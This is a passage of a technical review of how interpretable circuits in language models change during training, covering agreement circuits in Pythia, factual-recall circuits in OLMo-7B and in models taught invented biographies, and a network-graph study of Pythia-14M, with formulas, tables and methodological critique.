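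A single accuracy figure can hide changes in which sentences a model gets wrong. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (Michaelov and Arnett, 2025) splits the results for the PolyPythias models by sentence type. At first, the models nearly always preferred "is" to "are", but they preferred the plural form of most other verbs, which is more frequent in the training text. They then began to match the verb to the nearest noun, so accuracy rose for some sentences and fell for those with a misleading distractor. Later, accuracy improved on all types. Pythia-1B's remaining errors in Yao and colleagues' test also involve distractors that differ in number from the subject.

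The neuron count changed far more than accuracy did. The table gives k₅₀ for Pythia-1B and the median k₅₀ for eight of the 410M runs. It lists the other two 410M runs separately because their training was unstable.

| Training step | Pythia-1B | Median of eight 410M runs | 410M seed 3 | 410M seed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 473 | 491 | 446 |
| 5,000 | 83 | 154 | 68 | 357 |
| 8,000 | 42 | 51 | 35 | 349 |
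| 18,000 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 160 |
| 50,000 | 41 | 16 | 12 | 35 |
| 143,000 | 31 | 14 | 30 | 255 |

Most of the decline came before step 18,000, in the first eighth of training, and circuit sizes fluctuated after that. Pythia-1B's count doubled to 41 and then fell to 31. Among the eight stable runs, seed 2's count rose from 23 to 48 between steps 50,000 and 143,000, and seed 9's rose from 24 at step 18,000 to 58 at the end.

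All 21 neurons in Pythia-1B's set at step 18,000 had been in the set of 42 at step 8,000, and 20 of them were in the set of 41 at step 50,000. The Jaccard similarity between the sets of 42 and 21 is only 0.5 because half the neurons dropped out and no new ones joined.

k₅₀ covers only the subject's position, so it could fall because neurons at other positions took over some of the computation. A second test makes this less likely to be the full explanation. Yao and colleagues pooled the 1,024 top-ranked neurons from several positions and measured how much of the pool's contribution, beyond that of the attention heads, came from the top 16. At step 2,000, the top 16 provided 12 per cent of the gain in necessity and 18 per cent of the gain in sufficiency. At the end of training, they provided 52 and 65 per cent. The result was similar when the gradient was allowed to flow through later MLP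 layers, although this considerably changed the lower part of the ranking.

At the higher threshold of 70 per cent, the count still falls for most of training, but in Pythia-1B it rises again at the last checkpoint. Yao and colleagues attribute the rise to the final circuit's greater reliance on neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. The evidence for causal concentration is therefore strongest for the main part of the effect at the subject.

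Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, also found that Pythia-1B kept changing after its accuracy on agreement had levelled off. They trained a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared set of features for the activations of several checkpoints, on the model's middle layer. At 1 billion tokens, the important features included detectors for word pieces such as "-ists". By 4 billion, one feature responded to plural nouns for people in general. A general detector could replace many specific ones and so reduce the number of neurons needed. But 4 billion tokens is roughly step 2,000, when k₅₀ was still 555, so this shift came too early to explain the steepest drop.

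### Two runs with loss spikes

Van der Wal and colleagues classify only two of the 50 PolyPythias runs, seeds 3 and 4, as outliers. These are also the only runs with loss spikes (sudden jumps in training loss). In both, k₅₀ rose sharply at the time of the spike.

In seed 3, this happened around step 83,000. The model kept its skill at agreement, and the count fell again to 30 by the end. None of the 12 subject neurons in the set at step 50,000 was in the final set.

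In seed 4, the spike came around step 123,000 and the model lost much of its skill. It relearned agreement but finished with a circuit of 255 neurons, including only one of the 35 from step 50,000. Yao and colleagues suggest that the run ended before the circuit could shrink again. The timing fits, because only 20,000 steps remained after the spike, and the same run had still needed 160 neurons at step 18,000. The learning rate was also much lower by the time of the spike.

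These two runs suggest that a circuit tends to shrink again after a disruption, but they don't isolate the effect of the spike. Van der Wal and colleagues found that both models' weight statistics had diverged from those of the other runs long before their benchmark scores fell, so the spike may have been one symptom of a longer instability.

### A different head carries the number

Attention heads have to carry the subject's number to the last token, where the model predicts the verb. Yao and colleagues tested every head at the last token and ranked each by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency scores. Three heads in Pythia-1B account for most of the effect.

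| Training step | L15H7 (%) | L15H2 (%) | L13H7 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49.4 | 30.7 | at most 3.5 |
| 5,000 | 51.2 | 24.2 | 11.5 |
| 8,000 | 42.8 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| 18,000 | 24.5 | 15.1 | 41.1 |
| 50,000 | 8.5 | 13.9 | 54.9 |
| 143,000 | 3.9 | 14.2 | 67.1 |

The change was gradual, and for a while all three heads contributed. The two earlier heads took the number almost entirely from the subject's position, whereas by the end L13H7 also took it from the preposition, which had about half the effect of the subject. Some number information must therefore have moved from the subject to the preposition earlier in the network.

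Layer 15 is the model's last, so a head there writes almost directly to the output. Moving the job to layer 13 lets later MLP neurons process the grammatical number before the model predicts a verb. But the ten 410M runs showed no consistent direction of change. The leading head stayed the same in four runs, moved to an earlier layer in three, moved to a later layer in two, and was replaced by another head in the same layer in one. The set of three strongest heads changed in every run.

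Between step 2,000 and the end of training, the leading head's necessity score fell in eight of the ten runs, and the median dropped from 69 to 54 per cent. The score rose in the other two, including Pythia-1B, where it went from 49 to 67 per cent. Causal concentration therefore usually decreased among the heads, although it increased among the neurons at the subject. Part of the decrease could come from self-repair, which would lower the leading head's score.

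### Neurons that change route

To connect the two changes in Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues used a form of path patching on the 32 top-ranked neurons at each checkpoint, drawn from three positions: the subject, the preposition and the last token. For a neuron before the head, they swapped in its activation from the twin sentence and measured the effect on the verb. They then repeated the swap while holding fixed what one head received from that position. The part of the effect that disappeared must have travelled through that head:

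effect through head h = sufficiency of n − sufficiency of n with h blocked

If a neuron before head L13H7 has a sufficiency of 4 per cent, but only 1 per cent when the head is blocked, then 3 percentage points go through the head. For neurons after the head, the researchers swapped the head's activations, then restored the neuron's original activation to see how much of the head's effect the neuron had passed on.

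Early in training, the subject neurons worked mainly through L15H7. Later, many worked through both L15H7 and L13H7, and by the end most worked through L13H7. The sets of subject neurons at successive checkpoints overlap heavily, so many of the same neurons must have changed route. A change in the heads' weights could be enough to redirect their effect, even if the neurons still write the same output, because any later head can read it. The experiment can't distinguish this from a change in the neurons themselves.

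### Eighteen neurons and one head

For the last checkpoint of Pythia-1B, Yao and colleagues built a circuit small enough to examine piece by piece. It contains ten neurons at the subject in layers 1 to 12, head L13H7, and eight neurons at the last token in layers 14 and 15.

The ten subject neurons detect plurals. One of them, in layer 9, has an average activation of 3.55 on plural nouns, −0.11 on singular nouns and −0.09 on words that aren't nouns. The singular seems to be the default, with no comparable signal at this stage. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) reports the same asymmetry in Pythia-70M, using a different method. Removing plural features from a subject made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them made it choose plural verbs, while singular features gave less control. Results were similar in Gemma-2-2b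 and Llama-3.1-8b.

At the last token, some neurons respond to singular subjects and others to plural ones. Of these eight neurons, three favour the right verb and five work against it. Averaging the activations of those five raises the agreement gap by 25 per cent. Relevance patching gives such neurons negative scores, so a count of top-ranked neurons omits them even when they have a clear effect.

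The circuit scores 78 per cent for necessity and 83 per cent for sufficiency. Yao and colleagues obtained slightly higher scores, 83 and 88 per cent, by intervening on the head L13H7 and all of the roughly 115,000 MLP neurons in the same layers and positions. When they replaced the activations of the MLP neurons outside the circuit with those from sentences with the opposite number, the gap stayed at about 3.5. The head alone scores 67 and 68 per cent, so the 18 neurons add only 11 and 15 points, partly because the upstream ones act mainly through the head.

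Within the head, a single direction encodes grammatical number. Yao and colleagues found it with distributed alignment search, which trains a rotation of the activations until swapping one coordinate between twin sentences changes the verb as intended. The head's value output has 256 dimensions. Intervening on the learned direction gives a necessity of 71 per cent and a sufficiency of 71 per cent, slightly more than for the whole head, while the other 255 directions together give −5 and −3 per cent. The near-zero scores are better evidence than the high ones that the head carries number nowhere else, because a search trained to control the verb might be expected to find some direction that does so, and a choice between singular and plural needs only one.

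The circuit also works on sentences that weren't used to find it. On 80 sentences from Wikipedia, for which Yao and colleagues wrote the twins by hand, it scores 73 and 82 per cent. With a relative clause between subject and verb, as in "The guard that liked the doctor", it scores 86 and 89 per cent. New subjects and verbs make little difference to its sufficiency, but an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", lowers it to 42 per cent, perhaps because the neurons at the last token work only directly after a noun.

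### What the small circuit leaves out

Yao and colleagues selected the 18 neurons partly by hand. They took candidates from relevance patching, added a few whose outputs pointed along the direction for number, and then removed the three that mattered least from the resulting 21. All 18 rank among the top 35 by relevance patching, so the manual choices didn't bring in obscure neurons. Nobody assembled a comparable circuit for an earlier checkpoint, so the evidence that the circuit shrank comes from k₅₀ and the test with the best 16 neurons.

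The circuit also starts after the first MLP layer. Averaging that layer's output at the subject raises the loss on the right verb by 0.82 nats, whereas doing the same in layer 5 has almost no effect. Yao and colleagues think the first layer may build the number signal that the later neurons amplify and pass on. The loss could also rise because the first layer supplies much of what later layers need to identify the word at all. Either way, the full computation uses more than 18 neurons.

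L15H2 and the neurons at the preposition that feed L13H7 are also missing from the small circuit, although L15H2 still scores 14 per cent at the end of training. The circuit covers the main route for the subject's number but not the smaller routes that remain in the model.

The measurements across training all use English. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found that a single MLP neuron in the fully trained Gemma 2B promotes plural verb forms in both English and Spanish, so part of the mechanism can serve more than one language. Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints of BLOOM, a multilingual model, and found that the features behind agreement increasingly overlapped between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese late in training, but less so for Hindi and Arabic, which have more complex agreement. Neither study counted the neurons needed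 at successive checkpoints, so it is unknown whether agreement circuits in other languages shrink as the English one does.

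## Factual recall in OLMo-7B and in models given new facts

To complete "The official language of France is", a model has to retrieve a fact from its weights, whereas choosing between two names or two verb forms takes only the words in the sentence and some grammar. Two studies followed the circuits for such facts through training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) tracked OLMo-7B during its original pre-training and found that recall involved more and more attention heads over time. Ou and colleagues taught invented biographies to models that had already finished pre-training, and found that importance became increasingly concentrated in a few connections.

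### From the subject to the answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied how GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Early MLP layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. Attention then carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last position in the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then use the relation to pick the matching fact from the subject's position and copy it to the last position.

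Geva and colleagues examined what the subject's vector contained by applying the model's output layer to it and looking at the highest-ranked tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". In later layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's position cut this share by about 88 per cent, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30 per cent.

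They also blocked the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 per cent, and blocking the relation in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. In 68 per cent of prompts, at least one attention layer's output at the last position had the answer as its top token. In the subject's vector, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average, so the attention heads select a fact rather than just passing the vector on.

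The model often has more than one way to enrich the subject. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for small sets of layers that could process the subject well enough to give the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they found a second, usually deeper set for about 80 per cent of facts. They found these paths through interventions, so it is unclear whether the models normally use them. Even so, duplicate paths can make turnover appear in a circuit search when nothing has changed.

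### Knowledge circuits

In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a knowledge circuit as the subgraph that recalls a fact. They searched for these circuits by zeroing one edge at a time and discarding it if the answer's probability barely fell.

In GPT-2 Medium's circuit for recalling the official language of France, L14H13 is a relation head that attends to "language" and writes tokens related to languages. L14H7 is a mover head that attends to "France" and carries information from that position to the last one. Its output already contains "French". The MLP in layer 17 reads from both heads, and "French" then becomes the top-ranked token.

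On their own, these circuits reproduce the model's behaviour unevenly. Averaged over 14 kinds of knowledge, the circuits had the right answer to held-out questions among their top ten predictions 47 per cent of the time, close to the full model's 44 per cent. But the circuit for the languages of countries scored 75 per cent against the model's 16, and the circuit for the colours inside fruits scored 13 per cent against the model's 93. Neither circuit is faithful to the model, because a faithful circuit would score about the same as the model.

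### Tracing information flow backwards

Zeroing edges one at a time would take too long for a seven-billion-parameter model at dozens of checkpoints. Hakimi and colleagues instead used the method introduced in *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024). It starts from the final residual vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. That vector is the sum of what was already in the stream and what the last MLP layer added. The method scores each part of the sum, keeps the parts that score above a threshold, and does the same for the vectors they came from until it reaches the embeddings. For attention, it splits each head's output into one part for every position the head attends to.

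If a vector y is the sum of parts z₁, z₂ and so on, the importance of part j is

proximity(zⱼ) = max(‖y‖ − ‖zⱼ − y‖, 0)

importance(zⱼ) = proximity(zⱼ) ÷ Σₖ proximity(zₖ)

where ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Suppose y is (4, 2) and its parts are (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1). The size of y is 6, and the parts lie at distances of 2, 3 and 7 from it. Their proximities are therefore 4, 3 and 0, which gives importances of 57, 43 and 0 per cent. The third part scores zero because it works against the total, although removing it would change the total.

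This method needs only one forward pass and no corrupted prompt. On 50 sentences of the two-name task, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. The choice of corrupted prompt can also distort patching results. In the greater-than task, the usual corrupted prompt has a first year ending in 01. Ferrando and Voita found that GPT-2 small still used much the same heads on this prompt, because it still has to avoid 00. The greater-than heads became less important only when the year ended in 00.

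Without a twin, though, the routes include heads that do general work on any text. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both methods, notes that flow routes tend to give larger circuits with more generic components. The method also measures only how much a component contributes to a vector. Because it removes nothing, backup heads can't compensate and mask the head that normally does the work, but it can't show whether the model depends on that head.

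### Assigning roles in OLMo-7B

OLMo-7B has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers. Hakimi and colleagues traced routes at about 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens, and in the final model at 2.7 trillion tokens. Their test set has 160 facts in ten relations, such as capitals, company headquarters and film directors. They chose facts for which the final model gave the right first token a probability above 75 per cent, so the set excludes facts that the model learned and later forgot.

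The model reached 80 per cent accuracy on facts about places, languages and sports by 104 billion tokens, but took until 293 billion on facts with a person's name as the answer. The paper links this delay to the greater complexity of the name relations. Frequency may be a simpler explanation, because the subjects and answers in the first group each occur about 92,000 times on average in the training text, compared with about 2,000 in the second.

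A head's role depends on how often it appears in the routes for different tokens:

- A general head appears in more than 10 per cent of the routes across all tokens of the test sentences.
- An entity head passes the same threshold only when the count covers just the subjects and answers.
- A relation-answer head passes it only for the answers in one relation, such as film directors.
- An answer-specific head passes it only for the answer to a single fact.

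Heads that meet none of these conditions count as inactive.

| Role | Heads at 20 billion tokens | Heads at the end | Chance of keeping the role until the next checkpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 94 | 233 | 95 |
| Entity | 0 | 13 | 45 |
| Relation-answer | 8 | 78 | 72 |
| Answer-specific | 11 | 99 | 48 |
| Inactive | 911 | 601 | 96 |

The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423, or from 11 to 41 per cent of all heads. General heads made up 83 per cent of the active heads at first and 55 per cent at the end. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that the model first relies on heads with broad functions and only later develops specialised ones.

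### Which components settle early

Hakimi and colleagues measured stability by using Jaccard similarity to compare the heads that had a given role at each checkpoint with those that had it in the final model. General heads were the most stable, with comparatively high similarity throughout. The early values understate their stability, because even if all 94 of the first general heads had kept their role, their similarity to the final set of 233 would be only 0.40.

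The set of answer-specific heads changed the most. Even at the last checkpoint before the final model, its similarity to the final set was only 0.2, meaning the two sets would share 33 heads if each had 99. But that checkpoint came at 838 billion tokens, so the comparison spans almost 1.9 trillion tokens of training.

Much of the turnover among these heads may come from the threshold, because a small change in the route for one fact can change a head's role. Each relation has between 12 and 20 facts. If the answers are one token long, a head that appears in the route for one of 17 film directors scores 6 per cent for that relation and counts as answer-specific. If it appears for two, it scores 12 per cent and counts as a relation-answer head.

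The counts of role changes fit this explanation. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens, Hakimi and colleagues recorded 427 switches from inactive to answer-specific and 402 in the opposite direction. Heads that kept crossing a threshold would produce similar counts in both directions, but so would real turnover at a steady rate. They report that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends, but heads could still have crossed each threshold often.

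Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less often than those in earlier and later layers. The MLP layers changed roles even less often. All 32 were active, and most had a general role. At around 146 to 167 billion training tokens, many became relation-answer components, but specialised MLP layers usually returned to the general role. MLP layers from the middle of the network onwards hardly changed roles.

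This doesn't show that the MLPs had stopped reorganising. Hakimi and colleagues used a threshold of 90 per cent for MLP layers rather than 10, and they treated each layer as one component. A layer with thousands of neurons is likely to do something for almost every token. In Pythia-1B, the neurons behind agreement changed greatly inside layers that would have looked constant at this level of detail.

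### Teaching new facts to trained models

Ou and colleagues studied continual pre-training, in which a trained model keeps learning to predict the next token on new text. They used GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5, which have between 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The new text was biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, city, university, field of study and employer. They trained the models on this text, which totalled 10 million tokens, for between 7 and 25 passes.

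A fifth of the people were real celebrities with invented details, and the rest were entirely invented. The new details about celebrities were easier to learn, both for the full model and for its circuits. Ou and colleagues conclude that models learn a fact more efficiently if it connects to something they already know. The celebrities' names were also familiar. The invented names were random combinations from fixed lists, so many invented people probably shared a first or last name, which would make them harder to tell apart.

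Details about people who appeared more often in the corpus were also easier to learn. Common and rare facts don't seem to require different circuits. In GPT-2 Small and Medium, circuits found using rare facts worked about as well on common facts as circuits found using common ones. The difference is therefore probably in how well the model has stored each person's details.

### How centralised a circuit is

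Ou and colleagues scored edges with EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages gradients, and kept a fixed number for each model. In GPT-2 Small, they kept 8,000 of 32,491 edges. To measure how unevenly importance was spread, they converted the absolute scores into shares and calculated their entropy:

P(e) = |S(e)| ÷ Σ |S(e′)|

H = −Σ P(e) log P(e)

S(e) is the score of edge e, and the sums cover every edge in the circuit. If four edges each have a share of 0.25, the entropy is log 4, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it falls to 0.94. The exponential of the entropy gives an effective number of edges, which here falls from 4 to about 2.6. Each model's circuit has the same number of edges at every checkpoint, so circuit size can't affect comparisons between that model's checkpoints.

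Entropy fell in all four models, quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small (about 70 million tokens), epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium (about 40 million) and epoch 1 in the two larger models (about 10 million), where an epoch is one pass through the corpus. The circuits' similarity to the final circuit also rose more slowly after this point. Ou and colleagues call the period before it "formation", when the circuit takes shape, and the period after it "optimisation", when the circuit's structure changes less and its computations improve.

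The drop in entropy is evidence that causal importance became concentrated in fewer edges, but not that hubs formed, since the most important edges could all touch different nodes. Noise may be a simpler explanation for part of the early drop. Before training, the models had no information about the invented facts, so the edge scores partly reflected noise, which tends to be spread widely. Entropy would fall as soon as some edges began to carry a real signal. Zhang and Wang's tests also suggest that such scores are least reliable on factual recall.

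To test the turning point more directly, Ou and colleagues took the sets of edges from four stages of GPT-2 Small's training and ran each set with the weights from every checkpoint. During formation, the choice of edges made no difference. Later, the sets from after the turning point performed 54 per cent better on average than those from before it. The change in structure therefore mattered for performance, although edges chosen with later weights should suit those weights better anyway.

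### Later layers before earlier ones

Ou and colleagues conclude that circuits develop from deep layers to shallow ones. During circuit formation in the GPT-2 models, mover heads appeared in the middle and deeper layers and relation heads became rarer. The share of active edges starting in those layers rose, while the share starting in lower layers fell. After the turning point, these shares levelled off but performance kept improving. They attribute this later improvement to the lower layers, which they think were storing richer information about each person.

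They didn't measure that storage directly, and the first half of the sequence has another possible explanation. They count a head as a mover if its direct effect on the answer through the subject's tokens is at least ten times its effect through the relation's tokens. Yao, Zhang and colleagues had already found mover heads in GPT-2 Medium for facts it had already learned. Some of the "new" mover heads may therefore have existed before the training on new facts, but had no information to move until the model stored some about the new people.

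There is stronger evidence that extraction comes first in models trained from scratch. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a 44-million-parameter transformer on similar biographies. It quickly learned which answers were common, then stopped improving for a long time before it learned facts about individuals. During this plateau, the position that predicts the answer attended increasingly to the person's name.

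To test whether this attention mattered, the researchers trained new models with attention patterns taken from checkpoints of the first model. Models given patterns from after the plateau didn't plateau. The researchers propose that the training signal can't efficiently reach the name's position, where the model has to store the fact, until the answer's position attends there. If so, the model can store facts quickly only once the extraction circuitry has formed. But the part of the circuit that gathers the parts of a name, in the first attention layer, formed within a few hundred steps, so the circuit doesn't simply form from deep layers to shallow ones.

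### Whether the circuits keep changing

Other studies of continual pre-training disagree about whether circuits stabilise. *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?* (2026) reports that measures such as the density of a circuit's connections rose sharply at first and levelled off after about five epochs. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that circuits in a one-billion-parameter Llama model reorganised repeatedly, with many edges changing within the first epoch and overlap with the original circuit continuing to fall.

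Ou and colleagues compared each circuit with the final one and found rising overlap, whereas the Llama study compared each circuit with the first and found falling overlap. These results are compatible because a circuit that changes gradually in one direction becomes less like its starting point and more like its end point. The rise and fall in the Llama circuits' performance between epochs is a stronger sign of instability than the falling overlap.

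Stability also depends on what the model learns next. When Ou and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small on another set of biographies, more than 60 per cent of the edges in its circuits changed. Mixing in some of the old biographies reduced forgetting.

### Two kinds of training

The findings of Hakimi et al. and Ou et al. on concentration can both be right. Hakimi et al. counted every head that passed a threshold for any of 160 facts, so the total could grow as different facts came to use different heads. Ou et al. fixed the number of edges and measured how unequal their scores were. Many more heads could make small contributions to recall while a few connections gained a larger share of the effect.

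The models also learned their facts under very different conditions. OLMo-7B learned them while training on trillions of tokens of varied text. The smaller models started with working recall circuits and were then trained only on short biographies built from templates, so some of the concentration may be an adaptation to this narrow material.

The OLMo-7B checkpoints start too late to show how recall first formed. At the first checkpoint, after 20 billion tokens, the model already ranked the right answer among its top ten predictions for every question about official languages. A formation phase like the one Ou and colleagues describe could have ended before then. Measuring entropy at earlier checkpoints of an ordinary pre-training run would show whether importance becomes concentrated there too.

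## The graph of components in Pythia-14M

Ou and colleagues found that importance can become concentrated in a few edges, but this can happen without any component becoming a hub. *Modeling Transformers as complex networks to analyze learning dynamics* (Rocchetti, 2025) looked for hubs by building a graph of a small model's components at each of 143 checkpoints and analysing it with network science. The graph grew, then shrank, and its most connected nodes changed. But the order of the layers alone would produce many of the apparent hubs, and Rocchetti had no baseline for separating that effect from learning.

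### How an edge is drawn

Pythia-14M has six layers, each with four attention heads and one MLP, which makes 30 components. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, the residual vector is 128 numbers long. The components hold 1.2 million of the model's 14.1 million parameters, and nearly all the rest are in the embeddings and the output layer.

To test for an edge from component i to component j in a later layer, Rocchetti runs the model twice on the same text. The first run is normal, and the second replaces i's output with zeros. The two outputs of j are then compared by their cosine similarity:

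S = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Here a is j's normal output, b is its output with i removed, and |a| and |b| are their lengths. S is 1 if the two outputs point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The graph has an edge from i to j if S is below a chosen threshold, and the weight of the edge is

w = 1 − S

If removing i changes j's output from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96, and the weight is 0.04. If the output changes to (4, −3), the similarity is 0 and the weight is 1. Rocchetti tried six thresholds between 0.1 and 1.0 and ranked the components using 0.7, which keeps only edges with a weight above 0.3.

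Cosine similarity ignores length, so if removing i halves j's output without changing its direction, the edge weight is zero. Conversely, when a component's output is very small, a trivial change can reverse its direction, producing a strong edge that hardly matters to the model.

These edges also differ from those in the circuits of earlier sections because the weight measures i's total effect on j, including any effect through other components. If A influences C only through B, the graph can still have an edge from A to C.

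### Degree, density, betweenness and closeness

An example graph has five components, with A in the first layer, B and C in the second, D in the third and E in the fourth. Its five edges are A to B with a weight of 0.8, A to C with 0.4, B to D with 0.6, C to D with 0.5, and D to E with 0.9.

Density is the number of edges divided by the number of ordered pairs of nodes, which is n(n − 1) for n nodes. This graph's density is 5/20, or 0.25. A node's weighted out-degree is the sum of the weights on its outgoing edges, which is 1.2 for A. Weighted in-degree is the same sum for incoming edges.

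Betweenness measures how often a node v lies on the shortest paths between other nodes:

betweenness(v) = Σ σ(s, t | v) ÷ σ(s, t)

σ(s, t) is the number of shortest paths from s to t, and σ(s, t | v) is the number of those that pass through v. If every edge has a length of 1, D lies on all the shortest paths from A, B and C to E and scores 3. B lies on one of the two shortest paths from A to D and one of the two from A to E, so it scores ½ + ½ = 1.

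Closeness is high for a node that is a short distance from many others. In NetworkX, the software library that Rocchetti used, the default formula is

closeness(v) = (r ÷ (n − 1)) × (r ÷ sum of distances)

where r is the number of nodes with a path to v, and the distances run along those paths. Three nodes have a path to D, at distances of 2, 1 and 1, so D's closeness is 3/4 × 3/4, or 0.56. Reversing all the edges before the calculation gives outward closeness, which measures how easily a node reaches others.

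| Node | Weighted in-degree | Weighted out-degree | Betweenness | Inward closeness | Outward closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| D | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| E | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Both path measures depend on how weights become distances, which Rocchetti doesn't specify. By default, NetworkX ignores weights and counts steps. If the user supplies weights, its *betweenness_centrality* function treats them as distances, so a strong edge becomes a long one. The route from A to D through B then has a length of 1.4 and the weaker route through C only 0.9, so B's betweenness falls to 0 and C's rises to 2, making C the gatekeeper. Using the inverse of each weight as the distance makes B the gatekeeper instead, with a betweenness of 2, while C's is 0.

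### What changed during training

Up to about step 20,000, or 42 billion tokens, the numbers of connected components and edges rose quickly, along with the model's score on the test text. The graph then began to lose components. Both counts fell again between about steps 60,000 and 80,000, and the score then improved slowly. Rocchetti interprets this sequence as exploration followed by consolidation and refinement.

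Density fluctuated without a clear trend, which is compatible with pruning because density depends on the number of nodes as well as edges. A graph with 100 edges among 25 nodes has a density of 0.167, and one with 64 edges among 20 nodes has a density of 0.168.

The distribution of edge weights developed a longer tail, with a few very strong edges and many weak ones. This is the study's most direct evidence of concentration, though it measures the strength of connections, not their effect on a task.

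Rocchetti also listed the components that scored above the 95th percentile on each measure at each checkpoint. The layers in the table are numbered from 0 to 5.

| Measure | Rocchetti's name for high scorers | Main high scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Out-degree | Spreaders | The embedding and the layer 0 MLP from about step 10,000, joined by layer 0 attention |
| In-degree | Gatherers | Attention heads at first; a layer 2 head, heads in layers 4 and 5 and the MLPs of layers 2 and 5 from about step 10,000 to 80,000; then layer 3 heads |
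| Betweenness | Gatekeepers | The MLPs of layers 1 to 3 and layer 2 attention for nearly all of training; the layer 4 MLP and attention in layers 3 and 4 until about step 100,000; then other layer 3 attention components |
| Closeness | Spreaders | Middle-layer heads until about step 10,000; the MLP and heads of layer 5 until about 80,000; then the layer 3 MLP and layer 4 heads |

The broadcasters were stable, while the gatherers and gatekeepers changed. Rocchetti concludes that the model was rerouting information and forming more efficient circuits, not just strengthening fixed ones.

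The closeness results are probably mislabelled. The layer 5 MLP is in the last layer and has no later component to send information to, so its outward closeness should be zero, like E's in the example. NetworkX measures inward distance by default, which would explain the MLP's high score. If so, the components Rocchetti describes as efficient spreaders are ones that many others can easily reach. The general rise in closeness still means paths became shorter or reached more nodes, but it isn't separate evidence of better broadcasting.

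Most components had a betweenness of zero, perhaps partly because the edges measure total effects. If A affects B and B affects C, A often has a measurable effect on C too, so the graph also links A directly to C, and the path with the fewest steps skips B. A component counts as a gatekeeper mainly where an indirect effect is too weak to pass the threshold, so small changes in edge weight could add or remove gatekeepers.

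### One passage from a well-known novel

All the graphs come from one text, the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. The passage contains the name "Dursley" three times and ends with "The Durs". The next token should be "ley", which an induction head can copy from earlier in the passage.

But the model doesn't need the earlier text to predict "ley". "Durs" is rarely followed by anything else, and even a very small model could store that association in its weights if the name appeared in its training data. Replacing "Dursley" with an invented name, or using random tokens as the induction studies did, would rule out this explanation.

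The score is also hard to interpret because Rocchetti plots the raw logit of "ley". Adding 3 to the logit of every token would raise this score by 3 and leave all the probabilities unchanged. A logit difference, like the one used for the two-name task, avoids this problem.

The edges also don't measure anything about predicting "ley". An edge means that removing one component changes another's output, whatever information that output carries. Two components could have a strong edge between them because both respond to commas. The repeated name affects the graph only by being in the text, and Rocchetti didn't test whether the high-scoring heads are induction heads. Olsson and colleagues found that in five- and six-layer models with MLPs, induction heads formed mostly in the second-to-last layer, which is layer 4 in Pythia-14M. Rocchetti's lists include layer 4 heads, but they also include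 heads from most other layers.

Zero ablation is another difficulty, especially for the layer 0 MLP. The previous-token head that Fittschen and colleagues studied needed only a constant from this layer, not information about the text, and zeroing the layer removes that constant. Pythia-14M's layer 0 MLP may likewise be a "broadcaster" only in the sense that it supplies a constant other components need. Rocchetti acknowledges that another ablation method, more texts or a larger model could give different results, and presents the study as a proof of concept.

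### The phases come after induction

Rocchetti looked for the structural signature of learning, with the formation of induction heads as the main example. Those heads form at around step 1,000, much earlier than the main changes in the graph. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models also begin to give non-random answers on benchmarks around then.

A formula in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* puts the onset earlier still. It predicts the number of training steps, U, at which induction heads start to emerge from the number of sequences per batch, B, and the length of each sequence in tokens, C:

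U = e^13.26 ÷ (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference. Pythia's batches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the predicted onset of induction-head formation is at about step 390. If Rocchetti's 143 checkpoints are the evenly spaced ones from step 1,000 onwards, the series begins after that onset, and the formation of induction heads takes up at most the first few points.

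The growth up to step 20,000 therefore lasts far longer than the change it is supposed to reflect. Some of it could reflect improvements to an existing induction circuit, but the model was also learning nearly everything else about language during that period.

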